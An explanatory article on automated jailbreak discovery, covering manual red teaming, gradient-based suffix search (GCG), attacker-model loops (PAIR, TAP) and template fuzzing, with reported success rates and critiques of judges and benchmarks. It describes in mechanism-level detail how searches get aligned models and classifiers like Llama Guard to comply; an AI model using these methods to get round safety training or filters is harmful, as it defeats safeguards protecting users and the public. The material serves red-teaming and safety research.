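# Automated discovery of jailbreak prompts as a test of aligned language models

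## What is a jailbreak, and why search for one automatically?

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as help in making a weapon. People have found jailbreaks for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude ever since these systems were released to the public, at first by manual trial and error. Since about 2022, researchers have also written programs that search for jailbreaks. Some do calculations with a model's internal numbers, and others use a second language model to write the prompts. Developers run these programs on their own models and then train the models on the prompts they find. An attacker could run the programs too, which is one reason researchers disagree about how much to publish.

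### How a model learns to refuse

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To write a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply ends. The choice of token usually involves chance, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

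The model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, determine what the function computes, and the developer sets them in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token better. The result is a base model, which continues text in the manner of the text it has seen. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because web pages do both. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes the usual next steps. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model on those. Then people compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a separate model to predict which reply they prefer and adjusts the language model until it scores well with that predictor. This last step is called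 reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Safety training is the part of this fine-tuning that deals with harmful requests. The developer includes such requests among the sample prompts and pairs them with refusals. In the narrow sense that matters for jailbreaks, an aligned model follows instructions but refuses requests its developer considers harmful.

Fine-tuning makes a refusal the likely continuation of prompts that resemble the training examples. It does not give the model a rule against weapons advice that software could look up, and much of what the model learned in pre-training remains in the weights. NIST therefore warns that attackers can target the fine-tuning to recover the abilities it was supposed to curb. Developers can test only a sample of prompts to see how far the refusals generalise beyond the examples. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis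 and Psounis (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^50, or 10^250, possible texts just fifty tokens long. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones for anyone to test.

Testing a model only with plain requests can miss unsafe behaviour, as a small experiment shows. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, took 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. The model gave no unsafe responses in English. Gaikwad then used software to translate the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and got 35 unsafe responses out of 375, or 9.3%. The exact rate is unreliable because a small classifier labelled the responses and no speaker of the languages checked the labels. The significance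 test (p = 0.0013) also overstates the evidence, because it treats the 375 prompts as independent when they are the same 75 requests in five languages. Still, direct translation, with no attempt to get round the model's refusals, was enough to turn some of them into answers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that harmful output is harder to extract from newer models, but that users can still sometimes get it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

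### The terms of an attack

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. The model under attack is the target model. Something also has to decide whether a given response counts as harmful compliance, and whatever does this, be it a person, a fixed rule or another model, is the judge. Damianakis and Psounis write down the attacker's problem for prompt injection, and the same form fits jailbreaks: among all texts x of a given length, find the one that maximises

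Pr[the judge marks the target's response to x as a success].

The probability accounts for random variation in the target's replies. The judge alone defines success, so a search will exploit the judge's mistakes, and every kind of judge makes them.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack gets a response that the judge marks harmful. This rate means little without the number of attempts per request. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, the attack success rate is 5% with one attempt per request and about 40% (1 − 0.95^10) with ten.

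Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and can compute with them, as the best-known white-box method, greedy coordinate gradient, requires. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the responses, as an ordinary customer does. Some jailbreaks are universal, meaning that one prompt or technique works across many different harmful requests. Some transfer, meaning that a prompt found on one model also succeeds against another, which makes the difference in access matter less. NIST points out that an attacker can search on a model with public weights and try the result on a commercial one whose weights are secret.

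### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads divert it from its user's task. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained of constantly seeing writers use "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking".

Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal the endings of detective novels. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the model refuses. The reader then asks for a confession letter in the murderer's voice, and the model writes one signed with the murderer's name. This is a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and the model's training to refuse has failed.

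Suppose the owner of a web page of kettle reviews hides a line in it telling any AI system to praise one brand. When a user asks an assistant to summarise the page, the summary praises that brand. This kind of attack is called a prompt injection. The user is the victim, and developers don't train models to refuse to praise kettles. NIST explains that the problem arises because a language model receives its instructions and its reading material together, as a single run of text.

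Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, getting content the model was trained to refuse, and an injection by its mechanism, overriding the instructions of an application or a user. Text hidden in an email that got a model to write forbidden content would be both. A message that makes a translation tool output computer code is only an injection, and many writers would call it "direct" if the user typed it. The distinction matters when reading the evidence because much of the recent work on automated attacks concerns injection, and a model can resist one kind of attack well and still be vulnerable to the other.

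### Red teaming by hand

The fullest early account of manual red teaming is Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get an AI assistant to behave badly. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At each turn, workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. They produced 38,961 attacks, about eight times as many as in the nearest comparable public collection. The researchers also used the workers' picks to train a preference model, which scores any reply for harmlessness.

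The study tested four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion weights. The first was a plain language model. The second was the same model with a long prompt of examples of good conduct. The third used rejection sampling, which meant it generated sixteen replies and showed only the two that a preference model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF.

By the harmlessness score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds showed no trend with size. The models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, in part because their replies tended to be evasive. The prompt full of good examples made almost no difference, which was a surprise because the same group had earlier found, using fixed sets of test prompts, that it reduced toxic output substantially. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts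 were less adversarial than a person in conversation. If so, the improvement measured by the fixed test disappeared once somebody was trying to break the model, which is probably the study's best argument for red teaming.

The result about size is weaker than it looks, because the trend appears only in the preference model's score, which RLHF training maximises. The workers' own ratings show no clear trend with size for any kind of model.

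The researchers acknowledge that the workers' attacks had gaps. No worker tried to obtain malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. The researchers had found in informal tests that the RLHF model was vulnerable to role-play attacks, but the released data contains none. Some workers asked for things like bomb-making instructions, and the researchers could not be sure that these workers knew enough to judge how harmful the answers were. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and a few of them, who were paid by the task, submitted many variations on a single fill-in-the-blank request for insults. People also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.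 Agreement rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no.

Those models are tiny by today's standards, but handmade attacks still work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a later crowdsourced effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on models that were state of the art at the time.

OpenAI has relied more on its testers' expertise than on their number. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes campaigns since 2022 in which the company gave outside specialists early access to its models. These specialists know things about law, medicine, laboratory practice or regional politics that the developer's staff may not. They also notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes began to imitate the user's voice, which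 a list of test prompts written beforehand would probably not have included.

The drawbacks Ahmad and colleagues list mostly concern people's time and endurance. A campaign is expensive and covers only one version of a product that may change the next month. Testers have to think like adversaries and read unpleasant material, which can harm them psychologically. As models learn more advanced science, fewer people can tell whether an answer is dangerous. OpenAI partly addresses these problems by turning findings into repeatable tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 produce many more prompts like those testers had written, then used a classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one.

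### The case for automation

Software can also do the attacking. A program can make thousands of attempts overnight, and a developer can run the same search, with the same budget, on each new version of a model and compare the results. This is hard to do with human testers, who may have left or learned new techniques between versions. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that human testers are inconsistent and overlook some kinds of attack.

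Another reason to automate the search, perhaps the main one for developers, is that training a model against a failure requires specific examples of it. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that collections of human-written attacks are too small for this, because the model soon fits the patterns in the collection and remains vulnerable to other attacks. At OpenAI, they trained an attacking model against a population of defending models, so that it kept producing new attacks as the defenders improved. They used these attacks in training GPT-5.6, the company's latest model at the time.

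On scenarios from a public prompt injection contest held in late 2025, GPT-Red found working attacks in more cases than the human contestants had. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model without GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt. These results are evidence about injection, not jailbreaks, and comparing humans with programs is awkward in any case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that contestants range from experts to beginners who repeatedly submit the same thing, so the average human is a poor yardstick, and that an attempt is far more work for a person than for a program. Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) had conceded that automated attackers tended either to repeat known tricks or to come up with new ones that failed.

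Coverage is the most doubtful of the claimed advantages. A program can try more wordings of a request than people can, but someone has to supply the requests. Gaikwad argues that a search confined to a fixed list of harms cannot show that the list is incomplete, and compares this to bank security. Cryptographers had spent years testing the mathematics of their systems when Ross Anderson studied actual cash machine fraud in 1993. He found that almost all of it came from faulty installation and human procedure, which more cryptanalysis would not have revealed. Software can also add to the list, and OpenAI has already used GPT-4T to brainstorm goals for its attacking model. But a model may miss harms that its developers overlooked, because they chose so much of its training. Gaikwad says the argument would be refuted if an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found locally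 specific harms as often as local evaluators do. For now, it seems sensible for people to look for new kinds of harm and for programs to search thoroughly within the known kinds.

Automated search is useful to a developer only if the prompts it finds reveal weaknesses the developer can repair. The judge must have been right that the response was harmful, and the prompt must represent a family of similar failures, so that training on it does more than teach the model to refuse that one string of words. So far, developers have patched their models and attackers have found new prompts, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a game of cat and mouse. This could be because each repair covers only the prompts already found, or because the repairs work well but the number of separate weaknesses is very large.

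## How does a search using a model's internals find a jailbreak?

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate how each part of a prompt affects the probability of a particular reply, then use the result to choose wording that makes that reply more likely. Researchers had fooled image classifiers with this kind of calculation for about a decade before it worked reliably on chatbots. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that made it reliable, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens added to the end, that makes the model more likely to comply.

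### Why text is harder to search than images

An image classifier turns the brightness values of an image's pixels into a probability for each label. An attacker defines a loss, a number that gets smaller as the classifier's output gets closer to the one the attacker wants. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Because each adjustment is tiny, the gradient predicts its effect well, and the final image can look unchanged to a person.

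Tokens can't be adjusted slightly, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". But the model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker who has the model's weights can adjust those numbers as if they were pixels. Zou and colleagues found such attacks relatively trivial to construct. However, the adjusted numbers usually match no token in the vocabulary, so nobody could type the result into a chatbot.

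### Searches before GCG

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found a way to use gradients on text anyway. They attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four subjects. They wanted the single change of letter that would increase the classifier's loss the most, and testing every possible change would have meant running the classifier once for each. Instead, they treated the presence of each letter as a quantity that could vary smoothly between 0 and 1, computed one gradient, and estimated the effect of every change from it:

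estimated change in loss = ∂L/∂(new letter) − ∂L/∂(old letter).

In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" in a story about Soweto changed the classifier's label from "world" (57% confidence) to "science and technology" (95% confidence). When the program could change up to a tenth of the letters in a story, it fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time, even when a wrong answer needed 90% confidence to count.

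Changing whole words was much less productive. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the right answer, so a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements close in meaning, and found 41 successful examples, about 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked instead for short sequences of tokens that would cause errors when added to any input. One sequence reduced a model's accuracy on a type of logical inference question from 89.94% to 0.55%.

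Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) made the next improvement with *AutoPrompt*, which they built to find out what a model had learned in pre-training, not to attack it. Their program added tokens to a film review so that the model would fill in a blank with a word indicating whether the review was positive. With these prompts, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote. AutoPrompt used the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then ran the model on each shortlisted prompt and kept the one that did best.

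*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) proposed using such searches to check models before release. Its algorithm, ARCA, searches for a prompt and an output together, such as an inoffensive sentence about a celebrity that the model continues with an insult. When the search changes an output token, the gradient shows how the change affects later tokens, but not how likely the model was to produce the new token. ARCA computes that likelihood exactly. For the rest, it averages gradients taken at several random tokens, because an estimate based on the current token alone is less accurate for very different tokens. ARCA found hundreds of prompts that made GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with no safety training, produce toxic statements about celebrities.

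### The failure against aligned models

In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) reported in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that these searches mostly failed on a model with safety training. They tested ARCA and GBDA. GBDA replaces each token with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary so that ordinary gradient methods apply. Each search had to insert text into an otherwise harmless conversation to make the model produce particular toxic words. When the inserted text came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, a Meta model with no safety training. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned into a better-behaved chatbot, ARCA succeeded only 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

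Either Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues made a test with known solutions. They ran GPT-2 on enormous numbers of token sequences until they found some that produced a very unlikely next word, then used ARCA and GBDA to search for any sequence with the same effect. ARCA passed 11% of these tests and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA passed only 31%. Because the searches usually missed solutions known to exist, their failure on Vicuna doesn't show that it has no jailbreaks. The results on LLaMA also suggest that the searches were weak. When the inserted text came before the question instead of after it, ARCA's success rate on LLaMA fell to 2%, although LLaMA had no safety training.

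Carlini and colleagues also attacked several public models that accept images as well as text. By adjusting pixels, they made every model produce the toxic text they wanted in every case. Such a model converts the image into embeddings and passes them to its language model along with those of the text, so the result shows that some input embeddings make the language models misbehave. It doesn't show that any sequence of actual tokens would do the same. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would find such a sequence, and the GCG paper, which Carlini and Nasr co-wrote, confirmed this.

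### What GCG optimises

GCG doesn't search for a prompt that produces a complete harmful answer. It searches for one that makes the model start its reply by agreeing. If x is the request, s the suffix and y an affirmative opening, the loss is

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s),

the negative log probability that the model begins its reply with y. If the model would begin this way one time in a million, the loss is 13.8 (using natural logarithms). If it would do so half the time, the loss is 0.69.

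The attacker wants a full answer, but the search targets only the opening of the reply, for which Zou and colleagues give two reasons. A request has many possible answers, and the model may be unlikely to produce the particular one an attacker writes out. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work for many. Targeting the opening works because the model continues from what it has already written, and a refusal is less likely once the reply has begun by agreeing. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already noticed this and asked the model to begin with a word of agreement, but with only marginal success.

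The opening also has to restate the request. If it only had to express agreement, the search could reduce the loss with a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless, and the model would agree to the harmless request instead.

### Why the gradient only makes a shortlist

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a suffix ten tokens long has about a million possible single-token replacements. Running the model on each one would take too long. A single gradient estimates the effect of every replacement at once, by the same reasoning as in HotFlip.

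The estimates are poor, however. A gradient describes what would happen if the prompt contained slightly less of the old token and slightly more of the new one, but an actual replacement removes the old token completely, and the loss may behave quite differently over that larger change. The estimates are still much better than guesses, so GCG uses them to pick out promising replacements. It runs the model on a random sample of these to get the true loss for each, and adopts the one with the lowest loss. Then it computes a new gradient and repeats the process.

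AutoPrompt works in nearly the same way, but it chooses one position in the prompt beforehand and tests replacements only there, while GCG compares replacements from every position in the suffix. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change and were surprised by how much it helped, since both programs ran the same number of tests in each round.

To find a universal suffix, GCG adds up the losses for many requests, each with its own affirmative opening:

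L(s) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, s).

The search favours a replacement that makes agreement more likely whatever the request, because it reduces every term of this sum, while one that exploits a quirk of a single request reduces only one. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with a single request and adding others as the suffix began to succeed. The sum can run over several models as well as several requests, which makes a suffix more likely to transfer.

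### AdvBench and the white-box results

Zou and colleagues built a test set called AdvBench to measure success. Half of it is 500 harmful strings, such as threats and misinformation, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The other half is 500 harmful behaviours, written as instructions. Here an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, and deciding whether it had sometimes took human judgment. The researchers wrote some examples of each kind by hand and had a model without safety training generate the rest.

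They ran GCG on two small chat models with public weights, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They searched for a separate prompt for each of the first 100 strings and each of the first 100 behaviours. For the universal test, they used 25 behaviours to find one suffix per model, then tried it on 100 other behaviours.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | Individual behaviours | Universal suffix, new behaviours |
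|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

GBDA and a similar method called PEZ produced none of the exact strings on either model.

The exact strings are the best test of the search, because the judge can't be mistaken about whether the output matches. GCG has a large advantage on them with both models. On harmful behaviours with Vicuna, it has almost no advantage, because AutoPrompt already succeeds nearly every time. Llama-2 was harder to attack, and the universal suffix did better on it (84%) than suffixes made for individual requests (56%). This seems odd at first, since a suffix made for one request only has to work on that request. Perhaps a search on a single request gets stuck more easily, while the combined loss from many requests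 guides it more reliably, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

### Why it had not worked before

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that every element of GCG already existed in some form, and they ask why earlier attempts had done so badly. They suspect that researchers were still thinking about text classifiers. An attack on a classifier has to stay close to the original text, or the correct label changes and the attack proves nothing, which rules out gibberish. But an aligned chatbot should not give harmful instructions whatever the prompt, so even a gibberish prompt counts as a success if it elicits them. Zou and colleagues add that extracting harmful content became a reasonable goal only once models were capable enough to produce it.

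This explanation fits HotFlip, with its 41 examples. It fits ARCA less well, since Carlini and colleagues let it insert any tokens and it still failed on Vicuna. Judging by the table, the choice of goal also seems to have been important. AutoPrompt was already three years old when it reached 98% on Vicuna with Zou and colleagues' loss and their method of combining requests. Carlini and colleagues had set the harder task of getting particular toxic words out of a harmless conversation. In the AdvBench behaviours test, the prompt already contains a harmful request and any compliant answer counts as a success. The better search probably made the difference for Llama-2 and for the exact strings.

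### What later variants tried to improve

Researchers have published many variants since. *Claudini* (2026) lists 33 methods of searching for tokens, dating from 2019 to 2026 and including GCG's forerunners.

Many of the variants try to make the search faster or keep it from getting stuck. Some average the gradient over several rounds, so that one bad estimate does less damage, and others change several tokens at once. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a search that predicts the gradient from numbers already available inside the model instead of computing it. The search still tests the shortlisted replacements exactly, and according to Zou and colleagues, those tests account for by far the largest part of the computation.

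Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tried a search that sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to escape a dead end. On a small Llama model, this raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when the judge only checked for common refusal phrases, but brought no clear improvement when GPT-4o judged the replies. They also ran ordinary GCG on three models, using little computation. It succeeded, as judged by GPT-4o, on 62.6% of AdvBench requests with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion weights, 39.9% with a Llama model of 1 billion and 4.0% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size, but the models also come from different developers and were trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. More computation might also have raised all three figures.

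Other variants search for readable text, because GCG's suffixes mostly look like gibberish, which a filter can detect. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) reports the same weakness in earlier attacks on classifiers, where simple rules could catch the ungrammatical triggers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already reported triggers that fooled classifiers and still looked natural to people. Some jailbreak searches achieve a similar effect by adding a term to the loss that penalises improbable text. This term rules out most of the suffixes the search could otherwise have used, so a low loss is harder to reach.

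The variants that change GCG's objective are the most informative, because they show how often GCG meets its original objective without producing a jailbreak. For *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on four models from the Llama and Gemma families and labelled 800 replies by hand. They counted a reply as a success only if it was complete, realistic and on topic, and about 90% of the attacks on each model failed. Llama-2 mostly refused. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but it agreed at first and then gave an incomplete or irrelevant answer. In one case, it the reply to a request about planting a bomb was gardening advice. Reducing the loss further made refusals rarer but useless answers more common, so the failure rate stayed above 80%.

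*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the same problem with two larger Qwen models. A universal suffix got them to comply, but their answers were about topics such as fitness tips and Marvel characters. Zou and colleagues had tried to prevent a similar failure by making the opening of the answer restate the request.

Zhu and colleagues instead chose openings that each model would naturally use and that tended to lead to full answers. GCG's success rate on Llama-3 then rose from 16% to 70%, and to 80% when the search could write the whole prompt rather than only a suffix. They conclude that Llama-3's safety training had not generalised to unseen openings. They also note that none of the replies contained seriously harmful information that wasn't already available online.

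Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, dropped the fixed opening as the goal. Their search samples replies from the target model, has a judge score how harmful each one is, and changes the prompt to increase the expected score. If the score is the probability that a reply is harmful, the search directly optimizes the attacker's objective as Damianakis and Psounis define it, rather than a substitute. In one of their examples, ordinary GCG gave a Gemma model a more than 60% chance of starting with the desired opening, but the model still completed the reply harmlessly. With the new objective and otherwise the same settings, GCG's success rate roughly doubled on Llama 3. On a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers, it rose from 2% to 50%, so a test using only the original GCG would have made that defence look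 almost perfect. The new search can still exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Why white-box search still matters

Keeping a model's weights secret prevents outsiders from running GCG on it directly. Models with public weights have no such protection, and their developers can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded.

Someone who runs such a model on their own computer may not need a suffix, since they can write the start of the reply themselves and let the model continue. When Zhu and colleagues did this, direct refusals disappeared, although many answers were still incomplete or off topic. A suffix is more useful against a chat service that runs a public model. The service's users can only send text, but an attacker can download the same model, run the search privately and send the finished prompt. Some suffixes that Zou and colleagues found on public models also worked on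 commercial models with secret weights.

Developers can also use white-box search on their own models, whether or not they publish the weights. Ebrahimi and colleagues argued in 2017 that attacks with full knowledge of a model can reveal much larger vulnerabilities than attacks without it. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), for example, uses GCG to test whether models trained to withstand adversarial suffixes can do so. It also runs a search that picks tokens at random, which helps show how much of GCG's success comes from the gradient and how much from making many attempts. Its main evaluation leaves out attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request, because these can change the whole prompt rather than only add tokens to the end.

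## How can one language model find jailbreaks in another?

A person who writes jailbreaks by hand revises each prompt according to whether the model refused the last one, answered half the question or answered a harmless version of it. Since 2022, researchers have given this work to a second language model. It needs only black-box access, meaning it can send messages and read the replies but has no gradient to follow. It also writes ordinary prose, which a filter for gibberish won't catch.

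### Half a million questions for a chatbot

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. A copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot replied, and a smaller model trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots flagged the offensive replies. The chatbot had only a handwritten prompt and no training to refuse requests, so its failures weren't jailbreaks in the strict sense, but later searches for jailbreaks have the same three roles.

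In the simplest version, the attacking copy of Gopher continued a list of questions to ask someone until it had produced 500,000 different ones. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%). To draw offensive replies more often, Perez and colleagues showed the attacker some of its successful questions as examples, or fine-tuned it on them. They also trained it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase a numerical reward. The reward was higher when the classifier was more confident that the chatbot's reply was offensive.

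Reinforcement learning raised the success rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible". The attacker mostly asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which often got an offensive answer. A developer who fixed that one problem would have fixed most of the failures the attacker found.

A different setting, which kept the attacker closer to ordinary text, produced questions about as varied and effective as those paid people had written for an earlier collection. But about 36% of the human questions were offensive in themselves, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning, so people more often tested how the chatbot handled abuse. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches find different failures and that developers should use both.

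Anything that scores a reply can act as the judge, so the same method works for other problems. Perez and colleagues also searched for replies that recited training data or gave out real phone numbers as the chatbot's own. When they generated whole conversations, they found that one offensive reply made further ones more likely.

### Attacker, target and judge

Most jailbreak searches of this kind run as a loop. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and the judge scores the reply. If the score is too low, the attacker receives the reply and the score and writes another prompt. The loop ends when the judge reports a success or the attacker reaches its limit on queries (prompts sent to the target).

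*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). Neither the attacker model nor the target needs extra training. The attacker can see its earlier attempts in its conversation, and it writes a short assessment of its progress with each new prompt. The target sees each prompt by itself, so it can't tell that the attacker has just tried something similar.

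On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It did far worse against Llama-2 (4%), Claude Instant 1.2 (3%) and Claude 2.1 (0%). All of these models are now several generations old. Llama Guard, a public classifier, judged which attempts succeeded. It rarely flags harmless replies, but it missed 47% of the jailbreaks in a sample labelled by people, so human judges would probably have counted more successes.

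PAIR often took more than the "twenty queries" in its paper's title. Its successful searches averaged 10 queries on Vicuna, 23.7 on GPT-4, 33 on GPT-3.5 and 56 on Llama-2. Failed searches on GPT-4 used the full budget of 90, so the average across all GPT-4 searches was about 58 queries per request (0.48 × 23.7 + 0.52 × 90).

PAIR still needs far fewer queries than GCG, which used about 256,000 per request in the same study and succeeded on 56% of requests with Vicuna and 2% with Llama-2. But GCG's queries run on the attacker's own computer, while PAIR's go to a company that charges for them and may notice the pattern.

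Chao and colleagues found that PAIR worked better with many short conversations than with a few long ones. This fits slightly awkwardly with the idea behind PAIR, that the attacker improves its prompt by learning from the replies. Fresh starts may have helped as much as the feedback did.

The prompts also transferred better than GCG's suffixes. Of the successful PAIR prompts found on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% for GCG. Chao and colleagues attribute the difference to PAIR's prompts being meaningful to people. A misleading sentence can work on any model that understands it, whereas a suffix may exploit a peculiarity of one model's weights.

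### Branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR with a method called TAP. At each step, the attacker writes several revisions of a prompt instead of one, so the attempts form a tree. Before any revisions are sent to the target, a second model, the evaluator, discards those that have drifted from the original request. The target replies to the rest, the evaluator scores the replies, and only the highest-scoring attempts go on to the next round.

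Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on the same 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures in brackets are the average number of queries to the target.

| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% (14.7) | 98% (11.8) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |
| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |

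TAP did better on every target, usually with fewer queries, although it needed twice as many on Claude 3 Opus. Mehrotra and colleagues tested each part of the method by removing it and attacking GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times to make up for the smaller number of attempts. When the evaluator no longer discarded off-topic prompts, the success rate was 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4. This pruning helps the search succeed because each round keeps only a fixed number of attempts, and off-topic prompts can take the places of useful ones.

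Adding the classifier Llama Guard to replace harmful replies with a refusal lowered TAP's success rate on GPT-4 only from 90% to 84%. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 96%, slightly higher than without the classifier, but TAP needed 50 queries instead of 16.2. The search treats the model and its classifier as a single target and looks for a prompt that gets past both.

PAIR's results on GPT-4 in the two papers (48% and 60%) aren't comparable, because the requests, the judge and the version of GPT-4 all differ. GCG's results vary even more. Mehrotra and colleagues cite the PAIR paper for a GCG success rate of 54% on Llama-2, but that paper's 2024 revision, which used new requests and Llama Guard as the judge, reports 2% in its main results. It is much safer to compare results within one of these studies than between them.

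### Mutating prompts that people wrote

Fuzzing starts with jailbreaks that people have already written, rather than with the bare request as PAIR and TAP do. The term comes from software testing, where a fuzzer feeds a program many slightly altered inputs to see which ones crash it. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) applied the idea to language models. It has a collection of jailbreak templates, which are prompts with a gap for the harmful request. In each round it chooses a template, has a language model alter it, and tries the result on the target.

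In *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025), which follows the same workflow, the program then combines the new template with each of a set of harmful questions and sends the resulting prompts to the target. A judge decides which replies are harmful. This kind of search looks for universal jailbreaks because it tests one template on many questions, whereas PAIR and TAP make a new prompt for every request.

A fuzzer that always alters its most successful template will produce many similar templates, while one that chooses at random will waste queries on templates that won't lead to jailbreaks. The method in *GPTFUZZER* is meant to balance these two approaches. The paper also reports that templates that failed against the target could succeed after being altered, so a developer who discards an old jailbreak that no longer works may be discarding a useful starting point. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes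 a 2024 fuzzer of this type that reached 93.14% on GPT-3.5 with an ensemble of prompts.

Recent work has focused on reducing the number of queries, since companies limit how often customers can send prompts and may suspend accounts after repeated failed attacks. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, found that a few words in a prompt usually account for most of a model's tendency to refuse it. They also trained simple classifiers to estimate a refusal score from the internal numbers of several public models. The scores ranked prompts in largely the same order across models, with rank correlations often close to 0.9 (1 would mean identical rankings).

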